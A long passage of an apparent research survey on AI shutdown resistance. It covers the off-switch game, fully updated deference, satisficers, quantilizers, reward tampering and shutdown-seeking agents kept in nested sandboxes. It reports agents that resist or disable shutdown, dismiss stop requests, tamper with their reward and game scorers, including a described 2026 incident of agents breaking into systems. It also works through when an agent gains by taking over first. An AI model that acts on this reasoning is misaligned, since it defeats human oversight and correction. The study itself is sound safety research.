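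Thornley replies that a neutral agent can still work towards distant goals. In his example, an agent can earn $1 now or $3 on the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. Under a stronger version of neutrality, which he derives from further conditions, the agent adds up its earnings for each possible run length as though its choice could not affect how long it will run. Taking the dollar gives 1 + 1 = 2, and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Neutrality therefore reduces performance mainly on tasks where the agent would have to secure its own extra time, and an operator can avoid much of this loss by deciding in advance how long the agent will run. Thorstad is right that the remaining loss is justified only if resistance to shutdown is a serious problem. Nobody has yet measured how large that loss would be for an agent doing real work.

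A more obvious drawback of strict myopia is that customers want agents that finish long tasks. *ProCredit* (2026) suggests how large this drawback could be. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a correct answer that takes 20 extra turns earns 36% of the credit, and one that takes 50 extra turns earns 8%. Models trained with discounting took fewer turns but lost accuracy, mostly on medium and hard tasks. A developer could lengthen the planning horizon a little with each new model. But a longer horizon restores part of the motive to keep running, and more capable models gain more from each added step.

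Another way to complete long tasks with short-sighted agents is to run them in a chain. A company could replace one agent that works for a month with thirty that each work for a day and leave notes for the next. If each agent cares only about its own day, none has a reason to protect the chain, and the company can end the project by not starting the next agent. If they all care about how the project turns out, today's agent has a reason to make sure that tomorrow's agent runs, and the chain behaves much like one long-lived agent.

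Thornley's condition doesn't rule out such helpers. According to a reply in the comments on the October update, an agent would create them if doing so looked useful at every possible length. Thornley points out that exact copies would share the original's neutrality. A capable helper without that neutrality would be hard to make, since the agent would face Salib's problem of controlling its successor. He also argues that a neutral agent would not spend resources to hide its helpers, so people would probably notice them.

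### A coefficient of zero

If these designs worked perfectly, greater capability would no longer strengthen the motive to resist shutdown, which corresponds to a reactor coefficient of zero. A reactor with no temperature feedback would not run away as the RBMK did, but if somebody added +0.002 of reactivity, its power would keep growing until a control rod went in. Similarly, a myopic or neutral agent would let people stop it but would carry on if nobody did. These designs make shutdown more reliable but don't provide damping, so they fail the sign test.

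A fixed period produces one kind of damping. In the 100-step example, the value of staying on falls with every step, from 50 units halfway through to nothing at the end, so the agent's motive to continue steadily weakens. This is the opposite of the SWE-bench results, where agents became less willing to stop as they neared the end of a task. But the damping depends on how much of the period is left, and at any given step a more capable agent still loses more by stopping.

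All of these designs act fast enough, because the agent's preferences are set before its run begins and need no sensor. The agent also has little reason to undo them, since an agent that cares only about today gains nothing today by starting to care about next year. Agents with gaps in their preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off, which might give them a reason to fill the gaps, but Thornley argues that they can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Developers are the greater threat to independence, because they can restore long-term incentives by changing the reward, and they have a motive to do so because long tasks bring in money.

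A motive of exactly zero would also pass the size test, because it would stay at zero however much the agent could earn. The trained language models are far from zero. Their willingness to pay for a later shutdown fell by between 5 and 20 percentage points in the main test, and it fell least when they had the most to gain.

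## Does uncertainty about what people want make an agent accept being switched off?

An agent might also accept shutdown because the order gives it information. Suppose its goal is to do what a person wants, but it isn't sure what that is. If the person reaches for the off-switch, the agent has evidence that it was about to do the wrong thing. Russell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model in which this gives the agent a reason to leave its off-switch working. That reason depends on the agent's uncertainty, which a more capable agent will probably be better at resolving.

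### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but knows only how likely the different values of U are. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or press the off-switch.

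A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is greater. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

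*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

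The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. A robot gains nothing from leaving itself open to a lightning strike, because lightning is as likely to strike when the robot's plan is good as when it is bad. A robot that is certain of U also learns nothing from the person's decision. Like the agents with fixed goals in the theory of instrumental convergence, it will bypass the switch if it thinks the person might make a mistake.

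### How the advantage shrinks

Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of σ. The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ × φ(0.5/σ) − 0.5 × P(U < 0)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With σ at 1, this is 0.352 − 0.154, or about 0.20. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more certain. The last column allows for a person who sometimes makes the wrong choice, and gives the error rate above which the robot does better by acting without asking:

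| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Advantage of waiting | Error rate that ends deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| 0.125 | 0.003% | 0.0000009 | 0.0002% |

Halving the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the advantage of deferring about twenty times smaller. An agent that learns what people want more quickly therefore loses its reason to defer sooner, so this form of damping weakens as the agent becomes more capable.

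But greater capability can also raise the stakes, which increases the advantage of waiting. If the robot's actions matter ten times as much but it is no more certain about them, the mean becomes 5 and the standard deviation 10. The advantage of waiting rises tenfold to about 2, and the robot still tolerates an error rate of 22%. The motive to defer weakens when the agent's confidence grows relative to the stakes.

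### People who make mistakes

A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the person's unreliability. When its beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ, they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and P(override) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term disappears as the robot's uncertainty does, but the second remains. If the robot is certain that an action is worth 0.5 and expects the person to reject it by mistake 12% of the time, waiting lowers its expected payoff by 0.06. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes, for several models of human error, that a robot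 without uncertainty will disable its switch unless the person is fully rational.

Developers can't solve this just by keeping the robot very unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified deferred to the person more but produced less value for them, and the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and uses them to work out what the person wants. They proved that a robot making the best use of this information obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational, and otherwise does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The less rational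 the person, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, but the longer the robot took to learn when to disobey.

If the robot has learned correctly, this decline in obedience does no harm, since it ignores only mistaken orders. But an outside observer can't tell whether a robot that ignores an order to stop is right to do so.

### An agent that knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI assistant may bypass even a perfectly rational person.

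In their example, the person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't know this, but it can tell whether the code for the job suits the old version or the new one, which the person can't. The four combinations are equally likely, and the value of running the code is:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
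| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average payoff is 1.75. This is the best plan for both of them, and it has the assistant act without permission half of the time.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer, even if neither of them knows everything. They point out that powerful systems may see more than people do because they compute faster and have more sensors. Giving the person more information, or the AI less, doesn't reliably make the AI defer more, and in some cases makes it defer less.

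Such an agent could still stop at the right times. *Human Control* (2023) proves that it will shut down when an attentive person would want it to, provided that, among other conditions, it knows what the person has observed and the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. But the agent would stop because it had reasoned that stopping was best, so its safety would depend on that reasoning being sound.

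### Wrong beliefs about what people want

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty about what people want could easily fail to make an agent accept being switched off. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot infers a person's goals from the person's behaviour.

Carey's robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. The two values are equally likely, and the robot doesn't know which is correct. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot reads the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The gamble then looks better to it than the safe option whatever the person prefers, so it has no reason to obey an order to take the safe option or shut down. The error and the unfavourable preferences occur together in 5% of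 cases. The expected loss from these cases is 2.5, more than the person could gain in all the others.

The person does better if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order. The person can then ask for the safe option and order a shutdown afterward, which gains 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the order works, it will. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module, comparable to a reactor's trip system, that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains errors.

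Milli and colleagues found a subtler version of the same problem. A robot whose model left out things the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant things to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, checks how well its model explains them, and keeps obeying if the model explains them badly.

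### An agent that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this a fundamental flaw and calls it the problem of fully updated deference.

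Suppose an AI thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. Making the right one is worth 100 and making the wrong one is worth nothing, so acting now is worth 50 on average. If the AI expects people to get 60 after shutting it down, shutdown is better than acting now. But it could also resist shutdown, find out which one they want, and then make it, which is worth nearly 100. A more capable AI gains more from resisting because it learns faster and produces more. And if people want neither, the AI may finish learning without finding that out.

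Yudkowsky adds that a capable agent can foresee that it will eventually stop learning from people, so it has a reason to protect itself while it is still unsure. A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* also implies that uncertainty about its goal can give an agent a reason to stay on. If an agent has a fixed chance of learning its true objective at each step, its best policy until then balances current reward against power, meaning the ability to do well under many possible objectives.

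The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute and includes Russell's replies. He argues that continuing to observe people is an action they might object to, for instance if it uses scarce resources, so unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the agent should propose it and wait, like the robot in the game. Russell also says that an agent can become certain of something false only if its initial beliefs ruled out the truth. If its final picture of human values were off by a tenth of a percent, he expects people would still do far better with its help than without it.

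Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people can now write down would lead an agent to values far from human ones. The post concludes that the two mainly disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody can correct.

Russell and Yudkowsky are closer on the narrower question of deference. Russell agrees that an agent certain of what the person will decide gains nothing by waiting, but he expects its values to be good enough by then that it no longer needs the feedback. If Yudkowsky is right, the feedback disappears when people need it most.

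### Could the uncertainty last?

Defenders of the approach can reply that an agent may always be uncertain about human values. People change their minds and face choices nobody has faced before. Rob may know Alice's taste in hotels very well but not know whether she would accept a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange, which is another of Russell's examples. If every new kind of action brings new doubt, the standard deviation in the table might never fall very low for the actions that matter most.

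This would preserve the motive to defer only if the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth, as Carey's example shows. The person must also know something the agent can't find out another way. If neither can resolve a doubt, waiting gains the agent nothing, and it will act on its average estimate.

People's decisions also have to be reliable enough for the agent to trust them. Neth returns to the hotel example, but now Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Rob would still be willing to hear her answer, but would ignore it. A sufficiently confident agent will not defer, no matter how rare such errors are.

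People often give misleading answers about what they want, because they lie, deceive themselves, or hide their preferences for strategic reasons. Neth doubts that developers could safely train an agent to ignore this possibility, since the agent needs an accurate view of human psychology for other work. Some agents in *ShutdownMod* dismissed genuine stop requests as suspicious.

Neth adds that the agent has to value information. The proof that free information never hurts on average assumes that an agent maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes do better by avoiding information, because it might mislead them. In many realistic problems, revising beliefs exactly also takes more computation than any computer can do. Neth accepts that an agent might still defer almost every time, but objects that deference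 isn't guaranteed and a single failure could be irreversible.

### The four tests

The papers prove results about idealised agents, mostly facing a single decision, and none of them shows that trained language models reason this way.

An agent's uncertainty about what people want acts as negative feedback because it makes the agent less inclined to act without supervision. This effect weakens as the agent learns, and can disappear once the agent knows everything the person knows. It would last at every level of capability only if the agent's uncertainty about important actions kept pace with its abilities and people could still resolve that uncertainty.

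An agent with a reason to ask does so before it acts, so the feedback arrives in time. But waiting for a person takes time, and the game includes no penalty for the delay. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the robot acts alone if waiting lowers the payoff by more than 0.002.

**Independence.** The off switch is still like a reactor trip, because a person has to decide whether to press it. Uncertainty about what people want gives the agent a reason to leave the switch connected, but the agent removes that uncertainty by learning. There is also no established way to build this kind of uncertainty into a language model.

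An agent whose uncertainty about what people want has a standard deviation of 1 would defer to a person who makes the wrong choice one time in five, but with a standard deviation of 0.25 it would not defer even to a person who is wrong one time in 200.

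## Would a capable agent stop because it has enough?

An agent that knows exactly what people want has no uncertainty left to restrain it, but people often want only a limited amount of something. Someone who asks for nine paper clips doesn't need nine million. An agent whose goal could be fully met would have no reason to continue once it met that goal, and a more capable agent would get there sooner. Developers could try to build such an agent. A clever agent might also satisfy itself by accident, if it learned to tamper with the signal that measures how well it is doing. By contrast, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* speculates that optimal agents tend to seek nearly all available resources.

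### Accepting anything good enough

A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected result. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected result reaches a threshold. If the threshold is nine paper clips, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough, and the satisficer doesn't go on to turn the planet into paper clips.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this contentment is unstable in an agent that can rewrite itself. For any goal U,

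E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

where E is the expected value. This holds because a satisficer sometimes passes up the better option and a maximiser never does. A satisficer can therefore reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the work to its new self. If the job is complicated and the rewriting is simple, that is the easier way to do it, and nothing in the satisficer's goal counts against it.

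A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, whose threshold is 9 clips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, she can take 9 clips or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 clips, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser, she would turn down the 9 to get 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. If Sally could commit to a whole plan in advance, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but only because she would already be acting as a maximiser.

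A satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, as other commenters objected, but it also has no reason to avoid changing. If it is offered 20 clips for certain or a 90% chance of an astronomical number, it accepts either, and its choice depends on a tie-breaking rule that the definition leaves out. The problem gets worse with capability, because a more capable agent has more plans that meet the threshold, including drastic ones. The counting argument about goals also applies here, since the agent may still be on in most of the acceptable futures.

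One repair is to put the limit inside the goal, so that clips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. The agent then rejects wild gambles, but it still maximises its chance of having nine clips. It can raise that chance by recounting the clips, guarding them and making spares. Going from 99% to 99.9% certainty is worth another 0.08 of a clip, so the reason to continue gets small but never quite reaches zero.

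Another fix requires the satisficer never to let its expected result later fall below the threshold. According to a reply under the post, such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off on reaching the threshold, so that it could never find out it had failed. It might also have built a helper to do the job, and a commenter warned that a helper could carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its threshold.

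### Choosing at random among the best

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, proposed a different restraint called a quantilizer. Its *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a set of actions that people trust, such as the trades an ordinary fund manager might make. It ranks them by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

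Suppose the trusted set holds 10,000 equally likely plans and q is 0.01. The quantilizer picks one of the best 100 at random, so each of those has a 1 in 100 chance instead of 1 in 10,000. No plan becomes more than 1/q, or 100, times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of picking at random from the trusted set. This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. If a random trusted plan has a one in a million chance of crashing the market, the quantilizer's risk of doing so is at most 1 in 10,000.

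The risk reaches that limit when all the harmful plans are also among the most profitable, which is the case people worry about. The limit applies to each decision separately, so the risk builds up over a long run, as an agent's mistakes do.

A smarter quantilizer ranks the plans better, but the factor of 100 stays the same, so the restraint holds as capability rises. However, the agent can do no better than the best of what people already do. To get a result that only one trusted plan in a billion achieves, an operator would have to set q to a billionth, and the guarantee would then allow a billion times the harm. Like a power limit on a reactor, q caps how hard the agent searches, and the operator can raise the cap.

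The guarantee also depends on the score that ranks the plans. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, found that a quantilizer has a better performance guarantee than other strategies if the trusted examples are good enough and the score overstates a plan's performance. If the score understates it, plain imitation or optimisation does better.

### Penalties on side effects

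Turner and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent for side effects, measured by how much an action changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose a drastic plan earns a reward of 10 and changes that ability by 4 units, a gentle plan earns 6 and changes it by 1, and the penalty is 2 per unit. The drastic plan nets 2 and the gentle plan nets 4, so the agent chooses the gentle plan. If a more capable agent earns three times as much from both plans with the same side effects, the drastic plan wins, 22 to 16. If the side effects also triple, the gentle plan wins again, 12 to 6. The restraint therefore weakens as rewards grow, unless the measured side effects grow about as fast or a developer keeps raising the penalty.

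### The Lebowski theorem

Some people expect a capable agent to stop without being designed to. In a 2018 tweet, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach claimed that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, describes the theorem as tongue-in-cheek and traces the idea to Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which clever machines avoid their work and some pretend to be stupid so they will be left in peace.

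The serious version of this argument concerns reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a forum post that presents the argument charitably, points out that an AI able to kill everyone to make paper clips could more easily bribe someone to change its code, or copy itself with an easier goal. If that satisfied it, the most capable systems would be the most likely to stop pursuing their original goals, and the feedback would be negative.

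But an agent whose goal is to have paper clips in the world would not achieve it by falsifying the reading on a counter. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes designing agents this way, by defining their goals over a learned model of the world instead of over their inputs. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, also studies when an agent has reason to tamper with its reward. Developers want agents that do their tasks, so they would adopt such a design if it worked, and it would also remove the accidental stopping point.

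The theorem also assumes that the agent prefers to do less work, all else being equal. An AI agent has no such preference unless training gives it one, as a penalty on long answers might.

### What happens after the agent gets its maximum reward

That leaves agents that do value the signal itself. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave an idealised agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own inputs before they reach it. An agent that seeks reward sets its reward to 1, the maximum, and keeps it there. It does so, at the latest, when it thinks the chance that such a box exists is above

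1/(2 − r)

where r is the average reward it expects from honest work. An agent that expects 0.5 needs to be 67% sure, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. Being good at the job therefore delays the tampering, but a more capable agent is also better at establishing that the box is there.

According to the Lebowski theorem, the agent would stop working at this point. Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code, which could end the supply of reward. In a simplified case, they show that the reward-seeker's best policy is now the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive. They compare its use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. Hibbard describes rats that chose electrical brain stimulation over food until they starved. Unlike those rats, Ring and Orseau's agent would plan ahead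 to prevent its own destruction.

They also considered agents that seek to reach a goal, predict their inputs correctly, or gain knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from made-up inputs, but it still tries to survive.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that such an agent is dangerous. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is, and an agent that sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. The agent can't tell from past experience whether its reward comes from the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, and from then on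 the agent works to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

In their account, the agent "will never stop" trying to make this more certain, because asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with humanity for all the energy on Earth.

How strong that motive is depends on how much the agent values the future. Suppose it already receives the maximum of 1 unit a year and loses everything if its arrangement breaks. The table gives its expected total for several levels of yearly risk, using the discount factor γ:

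| Yearly risk of losing the reward | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 | 1.998 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99 | 1.9998 |

An agent that values every year equally gains more from each tenfold cut in risk than from the one before, so it never has enough protection. With γ at 0.99, the first cut adds 41 units of value, the second adds 8, and all further protection adds less than 1. This is a kind of damping, because the agent's motive to seek protection weakens as it becomes safer, but it sets in only once the agent is very hard to dislodge. The impatient agent gains less than 0.02 from any amount of protection, so almost any penalty would deter it.

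Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes, among other things, that the agent tests both explanations of its reward and could beat humans in a contest for resources. They invite researchers to design agents that break these assumptions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the danger could start before any tampering, because an agent that expected to tamper one day would already have reason to preserve itself and to hide its intentions from people who might stop it.

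### What trained agents do

Some evidence comes from real agents, though most of it is about reward hacking in general. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes exploiting a badly chosen measure from interfering with the measurement. It calls the interference wireheading and treats it as a special case of reward hacking.

The clearest example of an agent abandoning its task after finding an easy reward comes from *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026). Metoyer trained agents in a small gridworld to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, agents earned reward by relieving three "needs" that grew over time, for instance by picking something up. Each need started at 0.5, and the reward was the fall in the sum of their squares, so an agent could earn at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 from them in one episode. Some agents also had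 a button that reset all three needs to zero.

Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second game, they learned it in all 20 runs without the button and in none of 20 with it. The bounded reward offered little to gain, but it was enough to keep agents from learning the task in nearly all runs.

These agents had failed to learn the best policy, rather than concluding that they had enough, and their choices of action stayed close to random. The best policy pressed the button once or twice and then finished the task, for a total reward of at least 1.46 on every layout that Metoyer checked. An agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75. A better learner would take the easy reward and do the task as well, so this kind of stopping should fade as capability rises. It was also easy to remove, since a penalty of 0.1 per press got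 the agents to finish the task again in every run. This is a preprint by one author about small games, and Metoyer worked out the comparison with the best policy only after the experiments.

Earlier studies that Metoyer reviews support the same conclusion. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more, and that the increase was sometimes sudden. Denison and colleagues found that language models trained on tasks with easily gamed rewards could go on to tamper with their own reward. In the MONA gridworld, the agent that blocked the camera did so to score again.

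The largest real case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems during a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how the test's scorer worked, so pursuing a score led them to do far more than the test required. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the test problems were impossible and that the agents delegated work to one another to learn how to get cheats past the scorer. OpenAI, not the agents, decided on the pauses in training that followed.

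The finding about the agents' motive is less certain than the finding about their activity. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records, and were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. The agents also never gained secure control of their reward, so the incident can't show what they would have done after gaining it. In this incident, though, looking for the easiest way to a high score did not lead the agents to stop.

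### The four tests

A satisficer with a fixed task has negative feedback in one respect, because a more capable one finishes sooner. However, its operator will probably give it bigger tasks, and the number of drastic plans it would accept also grows with its capability. A quantilizer's restraint stays constant, so it acts as a fixed limit, and a side-effect penalty needs adjusting as rewards grow. Reward tampering produces positive feedback in any agent that plans far ahead, because better planning lets it do more to protect its supply of reward.

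The designs act quickly enough because they shape each choice before the agent makes it. An agent that tampers with its reward might stop working immediately, but it could have a motive to protect the reward even before then.

The satisficer is weakest on independence, because Armstrong's satisficer can meet its own goal by rewriting itself. A quantilizer has no built-in motive to rewrite itself, but whoever runs it chooses q and gains by lowering it. Developers also have good reason to fix an agent that games its reward instead of working, and in Metoyer's experiments one small penalty was enough to do so.

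Only the quantilizer has a numerical limit on how often it might choose a disastrous plan, and that limit depends on how rare such plans are in the trusted set. If one trusted plan in a thousand were disastrous, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could choose a disastrous plan up to 10% of the time.

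## Can an agent be given a goal that makes it stop once it is too capable?

An agent whose goal is to make nine paper clips can go on guarding them after it has made them, but an agent whose goal is to be off can't do anything once it succeeds. Some philosophers and computer scientists have therefore proposed agents that seek their own shutdown, with an off-switch that only a dangerously capable agent could reach. Such an agent would do useful work until it became capable enough to reach the switch, and then it would turn itself off. Of all the candidates, this is the closest in form to a negative reactivity coefficient, because the rise in capability would itself cause the shutdown.

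### Why the sign of the rewards matters

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) asked how an ideal reward-maximiser would treat its own death. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run AIXI itself. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3 when those are the only possible observations. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that it observes nothing more because it has died. They prove that a reward-maximiser treats this kind of death exactly like a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 forever.

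Whether the agent avoids death or seeks it depends on how that 0 compares with the rewards for staying alive. For example, an agent might have to choose between staying where it is, which earns 0.5 at every step, and jumping off a cliff, which kills it. With a discount factor of 0.9, and counting the current step in full, staying is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying worth −5, while jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

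Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, because it makes every option worse by the same amount. Here it does, because the reward for being dead stays at 0. If that reward also fell to −1, jumping would be worth −10 and the agent's choice wouldn't change. Martin and colleagues prove that if no reward is negative, an agent that knows how its environment works avoids certain death as long as some other action is worth more than 0. If every reward is negative, the same agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one.

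"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests that negative rewards could work as a tripwire, because an agent that received them would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Nobody would have to define the dangerous level of ability or check for it. The paper also warns that such an agent would itself be a risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

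Negative rewards alone don't make an agent more motivated to shut itself off as it becomes more capable. An agent that does its job well might earn −0.1 per step while a poor one earns −0.5, so over ten steps the good agent loses 1 unit of reward and the poor one loses 5. If reaching the off switch means losing 2 units, the poor agent shuts itself off and the good one keeps running. A developer could correct this by adding a fixed per-step penalty that skill can't reduce.

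Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI, which has to learn how its environment works, becomes increasingly sure that it will survive, because it can never learn from its own death. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether an action kills half the time or never. Each time it takes the action and survives, the odds on the dangerous explanation halve, reaching 1 to 32 after five survivals. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the real risk. But if it never goes near a cliff, it can go on believing that jumping off one would kill it.

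The same reasoning creates a problem for an agent whose goal is to be off. If an unreliable off-switch fails five times in a row, the agent will be nearly certain that the switch doesn't work and will look for another way to be turned off.

### Shutdown in return for work

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. If nothing blocked its shutdown switch, such an agent would press it immediately and be useless. Goldstein and Robinson would therefore put barriers around the switch and remove them once the agent has done enough work.

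The barriers to shutdown depend on which ability people fear. If they fear hacking, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the agent can open only by breaking its codes. If they don't want the agent to get online, they could store the shutdown instructions on a website. They could also order the agent not to shut down, so that it could do so only if it had learned to disobey.

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for a shutdown goal. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A developer could define it as the agent's computing use falling below some threshold. To train for it, the developer could place a button in the training environment and give a large reward for each press. The same goal would suit an agent that manages a business and one that writes code.

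The second benefit is that the agent has little reason to entrench itself, meaning to keep protecting a goal it has already reached, because it can't act after it has shut down. It also can't wrongly believe it has shut down, because an agent that is still thinking can be sure it is still running.

Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that might disempower people before trying to shut itself down, because it fears failing and never getting another chance. They argue that an immediate attempt is more reliable, because people might thwart a takeover. Suppose pressing the shutdown switch now works 99% of the time, and taking over first would raise this to 99.9%. If the takeover itself fails 5% of the time, taking over first gives the agent about a 95% chance of shutting down (0.95 × 99.9%), so it does better to press the switch now. But an agent whose takeover would fail less than 0.9% of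 the time does better to take over first. Their argument therefore gets weaker as the agent gets more capable, unless the switch is so reliable that taking over first would add almost nothing.

The third benefit, which they think may be the largest, is early warning. An agent that developed a dangerous ability would use it to switch itself off, and its developers would learn of the ability without having to look for it.

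### A weak box inside a strong one

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a version in which the agent's primary goal is to shut down. Its secondary goal, if it can't do that, is to help the people using it.

He imagines two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The agent works in the inner one and communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages. A simple, fast and reliable off-switch is just outside the inner sandbox. The outer sandbox is as hard to escape as its builders can make it, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any agent capable enough to worry people could get out of it.

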